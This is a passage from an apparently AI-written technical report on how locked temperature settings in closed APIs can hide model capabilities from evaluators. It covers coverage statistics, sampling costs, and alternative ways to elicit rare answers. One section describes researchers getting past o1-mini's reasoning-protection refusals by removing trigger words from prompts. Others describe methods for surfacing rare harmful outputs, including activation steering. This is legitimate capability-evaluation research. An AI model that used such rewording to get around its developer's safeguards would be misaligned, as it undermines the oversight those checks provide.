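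The table also shows that both models tolerated high temperatures better with more training, though the paper does not emphasise this. At a temperature of 1.6, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 4% of problems in one attempt after the first round of training and 35% after the eighth. This agrees with Du and colleagues' earlier finding that models trained further on a task do best at higher temperatures, and with the high temperature that Polaris's developers recommend.

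Raising the temperature moderately changes an early decision only slightly more often, and it also makes later tokens more random. If a model begins with one token 99% of the time and its only alternative 1% of the time at temperature 1, the alternative's share rises to 2.8% at temperature 1.3 and 5.4% at 1.6, while thousands of later tokens also become more random. Picking the first token with even odds raises the alternative's share to 50% without adding randomness to how later tokens are sampled, but forcing a first token requires something like prefill, which Anthropic's newer models reject.

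Separate evidence suggests that randomness late in a chain often matters less. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on its answer. The models often kept writing long after that point. Replacing one of these late steps with unrelated text changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a random other step lowered it by about 2 points. On MATH-500 and hard science questions, however, cutting the chain at one of these late steps gave no benefit over cutting it nearby, so the later text may still affect the answer there. The number of tokens in a chain is therefore a poor guide to how many of its random draws affect the answer.

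### Why a flat average proves little

Several papers report that temperature makes no difference to a reasoning model's score. They nearly always mean the score for one attempt.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger comparisons of this kind in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Their test has 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as a birth date that differs between two biographies. A model gets full credit only if it gives every verified version from memory and adds nothing false. They ran four open-weight models at temperatures 0 and 1, with the other settings unchanged.

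| Model | Full credit at 0 | Full credit at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.81% | 16.00% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.93% | 20.66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% |

No difference between temperatures reaches half a percentage point, and none is statistically significant. Turning reasoning on raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B by almost 13 points. For a single attempt at this kind of question, how much the model reasons affects the score far more than its temperature does. The test measures memory, though, so it provides little evidence about long mathematical or technical work.

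Pan and colleagues also report scores for closed models, which they say they ran at temperature 0. These include Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose own API rejects that value. Perhaps the requests went through a reseller that dropped the setting. This doesn't affect the comparison of temperatures, which covers only the four open-weight models.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller check of whether their results depended on greedy decoding. At temperature 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 97.2% of a set of planning problems, compared with 95.0% with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on mathematics. Each test had 60 questions, so that drop is four questions and could easily be chance.

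An average single-attempt score that stays flat across temperatures can hide large differences in coverage. GPT-OSS-120B gave a full answer to 246 questions at temperature 0 and to 248 at temperature 1. The 248 could be the same 246 plus two more, or they could leave out 100 of those and include 102 others.

The possible range is easy to work out. If *m* is the average success rate in one attempt, coverage after *k* attempts must satisfy

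$$m \;\le\; \text{coverage at } k \;\le\; 1-(1-m)^k$$

Coverage equals the lower limit when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest, because extra samples then solve no more problems. It equals the upper limit when every problem has the same success rate *m*. If success rates differ between problems, coverage falls below the upper limit because the pass@k formula is concave in the success rate.

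GPT-OSS-120B scores 22.67% on one attempt at temperature 1 and 22.49% at temperature 0. After ten attempts, its coverage at temperature 1 could be anything from about 23% to 92%. At temperature 0, coverage would stay at 22.49%, apart from any randomness in the hardware or software. Coverage at the two temperatures could therefore be about the same or differ by almost 70 points.

Wu and colleagues' data show a milder version of this in practice. For Qwen3-4B, the average success rate over 1,024 attempts was nearly identical across temperatures on each test, but the differences in coverage between temperatures on AIME 2025 grew with the number of attempts. In the smaller check by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer in all three attempts at temperature 0.6 on only 75% of questions, so another attempt could have changed the result on the remaining quarter.

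### How far can small open models stand in for closed ones?

Experiments on small open models can show how an effect works, but not how large it is in a closed frontier model. The 7.3-point gain is not a reliable estimate for Claude or GPT-6, because it depends on a baseline of 0.6 and a twelvefold difference in attempts, and it comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The experiments of Wu and colleagues show no clear relationship between model size and gain. The average gain was 9.2 points for the smallest model and 4.8 for the largest, but the largest had already solved 97% of the MATH-500 problems and 93% of Hi-ToM at temperature 0.6, so it had little left to gain there. Its largest gain, 7.4 points, was on LiveCodeBench, where every model failed on most problems. The gain may depend on how many problems lie just beyond a model's reach, and for a stronger model those problems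 are harder.

Training is a bigger obstacle to extrapolating from small models to frontier models. If reinforcement learning concentrates a model on a few approaches, a frontier model could need a temperature above 1 to show its full range, and fixing the temperature at 1 would be more limiting than the small-model results suggest. The same concentration could also mean that a moderate change in temperature has almost no effect, because the probability of a token already at 99.99% would barely change. The results from Polaris and from the late versions of the models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment fit the first possibility, but all of these models have 4 billion parameters or fewer.

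GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model in these comparisons, was tested only on single attempts. Orly and colleagues tested the largest model for coverage, GPT-OSS-20B. At 1,024 attempts, its best temperature was 0.9 on code and 1.2 on mathematics. A temperature fixed at 1 would be close to the best value in both cases, which is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from one model on two tests.

All of these experiments use problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent that spends hours searching files, running programs and reading error messages makes many more decisions, and it gets feedback when some of them are wrong. That feedback could let the agent recover from a bad random choice. But the agent could also be stuck with an early bad choice if it has already spent most of its time on the wrong approach. Results on AIME and GSM8K don't show which effect is stronger, so an evaluator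 interested in long cyberattacks or research projects would need to vary the temperature of an open-weight agent on those tasks.

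## How much ability could a locked setting hide from an evaluator?

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much coverage a closed reasoning model loses at its locked settings. Two searches of preprints found no such measurement, but they were narrow and could have missed one. Once the settings are locked, outsiders can't run the model at other settings to compare the results, and no provider is known to have published such a comparison.

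Evaluators who find a setting locked tend to continue with the default. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), a study of long documents, requested temperature 0 on every call. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected the setting, so the software retried without it, including on all 2,366 calls to Opus 4.7. The researchers note that this adds random variation to the two models' scores, but they don't estimate whether either model would have done better at another temperature.

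The nearest evidence comes from closed models that still accepted a temperature setting. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), which tests mental imagery, found no significant difference between temperatures 0.1, 0.55 and 1 on Gemini 3 Pro. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of false claims in long conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. Anthropic's API already locked the temperature when thinking was on, so the run at 0 must have had thinking off. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash each physics question 30 times at temperatures 0.7 and 1, and its main findings were the same at both.

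All three report average scores, which are evidence against a large loss in single-attempt performance on these tasks but give little information about how many problems a model would solve at least once in a hundred attempts.

### How many extra attempts make up for a lock?

Extra attempts can make up for a lower success rate, which gives a way to put a size on the loss. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*\* per attempt at its best temperature and *p* at the locked one. If an evaluator would have made *k* attempts at the best temperature, the number *k*′ that gives the same chance of success at the locked one satisfies (1 − *p*)^*k*′ = (1 − *p*\*)^*k*. Taking logarithms gives

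$$\frac{k'}{k} = \frac{\ln(1-p^*)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{p^*}{p}$$

The approximation is good when both rates are small. The table works through a problem with a best rate of 0.02.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed to match the best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (best temperature) | 0.87 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | about 201 |
| 0.002 | 0.18 | about 1,009 |

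If the locked setting is within a problem's efficient range, where the success rate is at least half its peak, an evaluator therefore needs at most about twice as many attempts as at the best setting. The ratio can be higher on easy problems, but the number of extra attempts is small. For example, if the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the evaluator needs about four attempts instead of one for the same chance of at least one success.

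An evaluator who can't run more attempts to compensate loses coverage. When the success rate per attempt is small, halving it lowers the chance of solving a problem by at most about 25 percentage points, whatever the number of attempts. Cutting it to a tenth can lower that chance by up to 70 points. The table's two examples are close to these worst cases.

The average loss over a whole test is smaller, because most problems are either much easier or much harder than the worst case. In Brown and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Lite, each doubling of attempts added about 5 points of coverage on average, so halving every problem's success rate would lower coverage by roughly 5 points, and a tenfold reduction would lower it by about 17.

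### What the extra attempts cost

Anthropic charged $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026. The number of tokens per attempt varies widely between tasks. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B averaged 7,325 tokens at temperature 0.6. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) allowed Claude Opus 5 up to 24,000 tokens per response at high effort, which serves as the high figure here. At Opus 5.5's price, a test of 200 problems would cost as follows.

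| Locked success rate | Attempts per problem | Cost at 7,325 tokens each | Cost at 24,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the best | 100 | $2,930 | $9,600 |
| Half the best | 201 | $5,890 | $19,300 |
| A tenth of the best | 1,009 | $29,600 | $96,900 |

Input tokens add little to the cost if the prompts are short, and Anthropic halves the price of requests sent in batches. An evaluator can also stop working on a problem after the first correct answer, so only unsolved problems need the full number of attempts.

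Doubling the cost of a test would inconvenience most evaluators, but a tenfold increase could stop a small academic group from running it. Long agent tasks are even more expensive to test. If one attempt at a simulated cyberattack costs $50, a hundred attempts at that single task cost $5,000 and 1,009 cost about $50,000.

The evaluator also doesn't know which row of the table applies, because the ratio *p*\*/*p* depends on the success rate at temperatures the API doesn't allow, and it varies by problem.

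### Why the loss may be small

A temperature of 1 often gives close to the best coverage. Orly and colleagues report GPT-OSS 20B's coverage on LiveCodeBench at every temperature they tested, for 1 to 512 attempts. Coverage at temperature 1 was always within one percentage point of the best. With 256 attempts, the model solved 94.2% of the problems at temperature 1 and 94.5% at the best temperature. By interpolation between their results, it would have needed about 280 attempts at temperature 1 to reach 94.5%.

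A lock at a low temperature would have hidden far more ability. At temperature 0.1, the same model solved 81.4% with 512 attempts, slightly less than it solved with 24 attempts at temperature 1. Providers that lock the temperature at 1 have therefore chosen a much better setting for coverage than the low temperatures many evaluators use by habit.

A second attempt can make up for using temperature 1, even where that setting is clearly worse for a single attempt. Mistral 7B Instruct solved 21.1% of problems in two attempts at temperature 1, compared with 18.6% in one attempt at its best temperature.

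A lock also prevents evaluators from using greedy decoding (temperature 0), but greedy decoding can understate a reasoning model's ability. *HalluHard* used temperature 0 for most of its models to reduce random variation. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, a Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per parameter scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at temperature 0.6. The share of responses that looped fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that reached the length limit halved. A full-precision model might loop less and gain less from the higher temperature. An 8-billion-parameter version looped in at least 90% of responses at both temperatures and gained only 1.2 points.

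The evidence from an uncompressed model is weaker. *Query Your Way Out* (2026) tests models on 120 puzzles that they solve by asking questions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 6.7% at temperature 0.2 and 8.3% at temperature 1, a difference of two puzzles. GPT-5 solved 33.3% at its "low" effort setting, so raising R1's temperature closed very little of the gap between the models.

The point about greedy decoding matters mostly for single-attempt scores. An evaluator measuring coverage across many attempts would not have used greedy decoding anyway, so a lock that prevents it does not help them.

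### Why the loss may be large

The cost grows quickly once the locked temperature falls outside the efficient range. Suppose a problem's temperature profile is bell-shaped, as Orly and colleagues assume in part of their analysis. If *h* is half the width of the efficient range and *d* is the distance from the best temperature to the locked one, then for small success rates

$$\frac{p^*}{p} = 2^{(d/h)^2}$$

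At the edge of the efficient range, this gives a factor of 2. The factor rises to 16 at twice that distance from the best temperature and 512 at three times. A problem with a best temperature of 0.6 and an efficient range from 0.4 to 0.8 would need about 16 times as many attempts at temperature 1 as at 0.6. Real profiles aren't exactly bell-shaped, but Orly and colleagues report that they keep falling rapidly beyond the half-peak point. The ranges also narrow as problems get harder, so the largest factors are most likely on the problems that a model solves least often.

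Some reasoning models may perform best at a temperature of 0.6. *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences* (2025) trained several models to write long chains of thought and tested them on AIME 2024 problems at different temperatures. Pass@k was generally highest at 0.6, and average accuracy declined above 0.8. Locking the temperature at 1 would have understated these models' ability in both single and repeated attempts.

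Wu and colleagues' results suggest larger losses on particular problems but can't establish their size. Qwen3-4B solved the sine problem twice at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 0.02% to 0.7% at the lower temperature and 0 to 0.36% at the higher one, so the ratio of the first rate to the second could be below 1 or very large.

Extra attempts don't help an evaluator who needs the model to succeed the first time. An attacker inside a monitored network may get only one try before the defenders respond, and the result of two tries can't substitute for the chance of success on that one. A lower temperature would often have been the better choice here.

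*ClosureBench* (2026) suggests that overall accuracy can hide such a loss. It tests whether models reason correctly about when to treat unstated facts as false. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed overall accuracy by less than one point for four models. But on a narrower measure involving switches between such assumptions, DeepSeek Pro lost 16.32 points and DeepSeek Flash lost 9.55. DeepSeek's own API has ignored temperature in thinking mode, so these drops show an effect of temperature only if the models ran without thinking or on another company's servers.

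A fixed top-p that removes every route to the answer would cost even more, because *p* would then be zero.

### Forecasting outputs too rare to see

The hardest case for an evaluator is an ability or harmful behaviour that never appears in the test. After 1,000 attempts without a success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate at the temperature used is below about 0.3%. If the rate could be ten times higher at another temperature, the limit there is about 3%.

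*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports sampling one model's responses to one prompt and finding no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1. This is weak evidence that temperature made the difference. If the true rates were equal and both runs had the same number of samples, all four would fall in the temperature 1 run 1 time in 16. But the confidence limits calculated from the run at 0.7 don't apply to the model at temperature 1.

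Some researchers try to forecast rare outputs from limited samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of many queries was to produce a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They call this the query's elicitation probability. The forecast then relies on a regular pattern among the most dangerous queries. If a query has elicitation probability *p*, its score is

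$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Among the highest scores, the log of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to queries too rare to appear there.

Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the top query in 1,000 has 1%. The line then predicts about 5% for the top query in 10,000 and 13% for the top query in 100,000. An evaluator could therefore expect some query in a larger set to produce the behaviour often, even though no query in a test of 1,000 does.

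When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time across all the test sizes they tried, and too low 34% of the time.

The method assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. An attacker who changes the queries in response to earlier failures breaks this assumption. The forecast of total risk also assumes the model samples at temperature 1. This suits an API locked at 1 if its top-p setting doesn't cut off the rare outputs. At another temperature, every query's elicitation probability could change, and the evaluator would have to fit a new line.

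Most of these experiments also relied on access that locked APIs restrict. The researchers usually calculated the probability of a specific harmful text from log-probabilities, or the probability of a keyword after a prefilled beginning. They also tried a version on Claude 3.5 Haiku that required only repeated sampling, with at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. A million responses of 7,325 tokens each from Opus 5.5 would cost about $147,000.

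Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked instead at many responses to the same query. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

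This comparison changes both the temperature and the number of attempts, so it doesn't show the effect of temperature alone. False alarms could also inflate the higher figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests after 10,000 samples each, even if every response were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms are much rarer than that, at least on its responses.

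Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model is 50 times as likely to write counts for one fiftieth. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires the model's weights.

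*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied even rarer events, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, in transformers of up to four layers. It assumed greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the choice of prompt. Its estimates don't carry over to sampling at temperature 1, where one prompt can produce many different outputs. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity.

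In principle, an evaluator could use importance sampling to estimate performance at another temperature from responses sampled at temperature 1. Each response would be weighted by how much more or less likely it would be at the other temperature. Calculating these weights requires the probabilities of all possible tokens at each step, which OpenAI doesn't return for its reasoning models. Each weight is also a product of ratios over thousands of tokens, so a few responses would probably dominate the estimate.

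### The product or the weights?

An evaluator who wants to know what customers can do with a product should test it at the locked setting, because customers, including criminals who work through the API, can't use any other. If the model could solve a task at temperature 0.7 but almost never does at the locked temperature of 1, the lock hides that ability from the evaluator but also keeps criminals from using it, so a test at 0.7 would overstate the danger of the product.

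Such a test still has to account for how many attempts customers make. In the earlier example, a success rate of 0.002 gives an evaluator with 100 attempts only an 18% chance of seeing a success. If customers make 10,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. This difference in the number of attempts can therefore matter more than the locked setting.

The locked setting is the wrong one for judging what the weights could do outside the product. Anyone who steals the weights, or gets them because the company releases them, can choose any temperature and remove any limit on top-p. The company could also lift the lock or serve the same weights with different settings. In these cases, the relevant success rate is *p*\*, and a failure at temperature 1 is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

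Temperature may affect refusals, since *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that features associated with refusal were less active at temperature 2 than at 1 in a small Qwen model. But anyone with the weights can do much more than change the temperature. They can train the model further, or alter its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, as Angell and colleagues did. An evaluator worried about stolen weights would therefore have an incomplete picture even if the API accepted every temperature.

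## What can an outside evaluator do instead?

An evaluator who can't set a model's temperature can still change the number of attempts, the prompt and, on many reasoning models, the effort setting. Each can bring out answers the model would otherwise rarely give, but none has quite the same effect as temperature. Full control over sampling requires either an open-weight model or an agreement with the developer.

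### More attempts at the locked setting

An outside evaluator can try each problem more times, within the API's rate limits, to show what other customers could get from the same product. If the locked setting halves a problem's success rate, about twice as many attempts make up for it. But extra attempts help little if the model keeps trying the same thing. *PRISM* (2026), a proposal for making model output more varied, describes this problem in models trained further after their initial training on text, where it makes rare but better answers hard to find. The cause can lie in the training data and the model's weights as well as in decoding, so a free choice of temperature might not solve the problem either.

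*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* supports this. It compares temperature, top-k, top-p and a related truncation rule with an oracle that knows how often a model reaches each final answer. It finds that all four fall well short of the oracle's pass@k. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer in 90% of attempts, another in 7% and the correct one in 3%. Five independent attempts include the correct answer only 14% of the time, but anyone who knew the three answers could submit them all and always succeed.

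An evaluator can check for repetition using only the model's answers. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, took 40 programs written for the same problem and asked GPT-4o-mini, for each pair, whether the two used the same idea. Their diversity score is the share of pairs that use different ideas:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pairs with the same idea}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

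Forty programs make 780 pairs. If 39 programs share one idea and the last uses another, the score is 0.05. If the programs divide evenly among four ideas, it is 0.77. Across the models and methods tested, a higher score was associated with a larger gain in coverage between one attempt and 200. A low score suggests that money would be better spent on a new prompt than on another hundred attempts with the old one, though it doesn't prove that the model has no other ideas.

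### Varied prompts

An evaluator can reword a problem, change the worked examples before it, or tell the model which approach to take. Any of these can change an early decision, as reordering the equations did in Nguyen and colleagues' artificial task. Their models were very small and overconfident, so the result shows how rewording could help but not how much it would help with a frontier model.

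There is also a mathematical reason to use several wordings when nobody knows which is best. Suppose there are *m* wordings, and the model solves the problem with probability *P*_q per attempt under wording *q*. If the evaluator divides *k* attempts equally, the chance that they all fail satisfies

$$\prod_{q=1}^{m}(1-P_q)^{k/m} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m}(1-P_q)^{k}$$

The right-hand side is the average chance of failure when the evaluator picks one wording at random and uses it for every attempt. The left-hand side is the geometric mean of the same failure probabilities, which is never larger than their arithmetic mean. The table gives an example with three wordings and 99 attempts.

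| How the evaluator uses 99 attempts | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| All with wording A (success rate 0) | 0% |
| All with wording B (0.1%) | 9% |
| All with wording C (3%) | 95% |
| All with one wording chosen at random | 35% |
| 33 with each wording | 65% |

An evaluator who knew that C was best would use it alone. Without that knowledge, dividing the attempts nearly doubles the chance of success.

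Assigning an approach is riskier than rewording because the instruction can give away part of the solution. Wang and colleagues had a model describe correct programs in words and gave the descriptions to GPT-4o-mini as hints. Even a description of about ten tokens significantly raised its success rate. If the evaluator knows which approach works, the test measures the model and the evaluator together. That may be the right test if the concern is a skilled attacker who uses the model as an assistant, but it overstates what the model could do for a novice. One safeguard is to write a fixed list of approaches before seeing any solutions and use the whole list on every problem.

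The locks don't prevent any of this. According to Anthropic (copy of 28 November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 restricts edits to an earlier conversation much as Fable 5.2 does. That doesn't affect an evaluator who starts a new conversation for each wording, because there is no earlier reasoning to invalidate.

### Asking for several answers at once

In separate attempts, the model can't deliberately avoid repeating its earlier answers because it doesn't see them. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues study two alternatives. In enumeration, the model writes several candidates in one response. In iterative sampling, it writes one at a time and sees those it has already written.

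*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a request for probabilities to the prompt. A typical prompt asks for five responses, each with a stated probability. It can also ask for only unusual responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The model writes these probabilities as ordinary text, so they are not the log-probabilities that some APIs withhold.

The method rests on a theory of why trained models repeat themselves. Developers train many models on human ratings, and Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They represent the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, the model before this training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so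 raters did favour typical answers. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the base model, the best policy under this reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the base model's probability and *r*_true is the true quality. Among answers of equal quality, raising the probabilities to the power γ works like dividing the temperature by γ, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Suppose the base model gives three equally good answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 2, the trained model's probabilities are 78%, 20% and 2%. A model sampled at temperature 1 can therefore already behave as if its temperature had been lowered. However, the theory covers training on human ratings, and reasoning models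 also get much of their training from problems with checkable answers.

Asking for a set of answers avoids some of this narrowing because even the most typical reply to such a request contains varied answers. Zhang and colleagues asked 500 times for the name of a US state, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same one about 95% of the time. When they asked it for all possible answers with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often the states' names appear in a large collection of web text.

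Asking for a list of answers seems to matter much more than asking for their probabilities. On 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, 100 separate responses covered 10% of the valid answers on average. Lists without probabilities covered 64%, and lists with probabilities covered 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from including probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the valid answers when simply asked to list them, but 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of GPT-4o's drop appears to come from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since a plain request placed there produced only 76.3%.

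Zhang and colleagues also tested 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of five answers was correct. "Step by step" means they prompted the model to think before answering.

| Model | Separate answers | Separate, step by step | List | List with probabilities | List with probabilities, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
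| GPT-4.1 | 51.3 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.6 | 46.3 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 47.8 |
| o3 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 69.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained up to 17 points, but the two dedicated reasoning models gained little. With verbalized sampling, OpenAI's o3 improved by at most 2.7 points (eight questions), and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. These questions mainly test memory, so they provide little evidence about hard mathematics or programming.

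On a long problem, a list has the further disadvantage that all five answers share one chain of reasoning, so the model may work out one solution carefully and guess the other four. Zhang and colleagues found that longer lists of poems were more varied but lower in quality. Lists also make lucky guesses more likely on tests with short answers. For example, a list of all 1,000 possible AIME answers would always include the right one.

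Verbalized sampling also does little to get past refusals, so it is unlikely to help an evaluator much in finding rare harmful answers. On 353 harmful requests to six models, the average refusal rate was 98.2% with ordinary prompts and 97.5% with the standard version of the method.

### Searching over plans

Wang and colleagues proposed PlanSearch, a method in which a model generates several ideas and then develops each one separately. They began with an experiment on 75 programming problems that GPT-4o-mini solved only some of the time. The model wrote five ideas for each problem and 25 programs for each idea. The programs for a given idea tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail, so success depended mostly on the idea.

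An evaluator should therefore try many ideas a few times each. Suppose 5% of the model's ideas for a problem are right, and a program based on a right idea works 90% of the time. Writing 25 programs for each of four ideas solves the problem about 19% of the time, while writing one program for each of 100 ideas solves it 99% of the time. Ordinary repeated attempts can achieve the same result if the model chooses a new idea each time, and PlanSearch is for cases where it doesn't.

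The method works as follows:

1. The model writes three to six observations about the problem, such as a property that any solution must have.
2. The software forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one. This makes between 7 and 22 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives new observations, and the software combines those in the same way.
4. The model turns each resulting combination into a plan in ordinary language. It then assumes that the plan is wrong, criticises it and writes another.
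5. The model translates each plan into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then into Python.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs per problem. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, IdeaSearch, in which the model writes one plan and then carries it out in a separate request. The table gives their results on LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024. The last column shows how much PlanSearch reduced the share of problems that remained unsolved after 200 ordinary attempts.

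| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch | Reduction in unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 64.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 60.6% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4% | 53.2% | 65.9% | 70.3% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 5% |

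The gains were large for the four ordinary models, and IdeaSearch alone provided more than half of the improvement. PlanSearch sometimes lowered the success rate of a single attempt, because many of its plans are deliberately unusual.

The o1-mini result matters most here because OpenAI's API fixed that model's temperature and top-p at 1. PlanSearch raised o1-mini's coverage by only half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues suggest that o1-mini already searches in its own reasoning, and that a score above 90% leaves little room for improvement. The high score can't be the whole explanation. On HumanEval+, an easier programming test, the ordinary models solved 89% to 98% of problems in 200 attempts without PlanSearch, and PlanSearch still removed 64% to 92% of the remaining failures. The problems that o1-mini failed may have been much harder.

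The researchers also had to change the method for o1-mini, which at first refused about 40% of the requests, probably because OpenAI was protecting the model's hidden reasoning. Removing the words "step", "steps" and "quote" from the prompts reduced refusals to less than 0.5%. They used GPT-4o for the rest and dropped the pseudocode stage. This was one test of one early reasoning model with a modified method, so it doesn't show that searching over plans is useless on current reasoning models.

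Refusals could cause a similar problem today, because Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards might treat a request for detailed observations as an attempt to extract its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a normal response with a label, so a scoring program that doesn't check the label could count the refusal as a failed attempt. If the API declined 40% of requests, a true success rate of 2% would then look like 1.2%. Customers can also have the API retry a declined request on another model, so an evaluator should leave this option off or record which model answered.

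PlanSearch also used more tokens, averaging 1,428 per program compared with 244 for ordinary attempts, so 200 PlanSearch programs use as many tokens as about 1,170 ordinary ones. When both methods had the same number of tokens, PlanSearch began to do better at around 10,000 tokens per problem. The token ratio could be different for current models because a reasoning model may think at every stage.

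The standard pass@k estimator assumes independent attempts, but PlanSearch programs can share an observation, and if it is wrong they may all fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a possible small bias, though they don't consider it a large concern. An evaluator could check for this bias by running the whole procedure several times.

### Varying the effort or the opening words

Many models with a locked temperature have an effort setting. Anthropic advises customers moving to Opus 5.5 to retest several effort levels instead of keeping their old one. Opus 5.5 also has a trial feature for changing effort between messages.

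Indirect evidence suggests that different problems benefit from different amounts of thinking. Nguyen and colleagues changed the opening words of the reasoning in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Openings that led to more checking improved performance on arithmetic in unusual number bases by up to 60%, while shorter chains of thought worked better on questions about capital cities. However, changing a provider's effort setting may not have the same effect as changing the opening words, and results on easy factual questions are weak evidence about whether a hard problem could be solvable only at low effort.

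Low effort can increase coverage for a fixed number of tokens, even if it lowers the success rate of each attempt. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time with 24,000 tokens at high effort and 1% of the time with 6,000 tokens at low effort. A hundred attempts at high effort have an 87% chance of solving it. The same number of tokens allows 400 attempts at low effort, which have a 98% chance. The advantage disappears if the problem requires a longer chain of thought than low effort allows.

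An evaluator can test whether different effort levels solve different problems by comparing a mix of levels with the best single level at equal cost. Comparing a hundred attempts at each of five levels with a hundred at one level would repeat the uneven comparison in Wu and colleagues' study of temperature.

Starting the response differently recovered some lost coverage in Nguyen and colleagues' small models, but this requires prefill, which Anthropic's newer models reject. An evaluator can ask for a particular opening in the prompt, but the model may apply the request only to its visible answer, not to the reasoning before it.

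### How these substitutes compare with temperature

An evaluator can't use the gain from a new prompt to estimate how much a new temperature would have helped, because a prompt can change how the tokens rank and may also add information or clarify the instructions.

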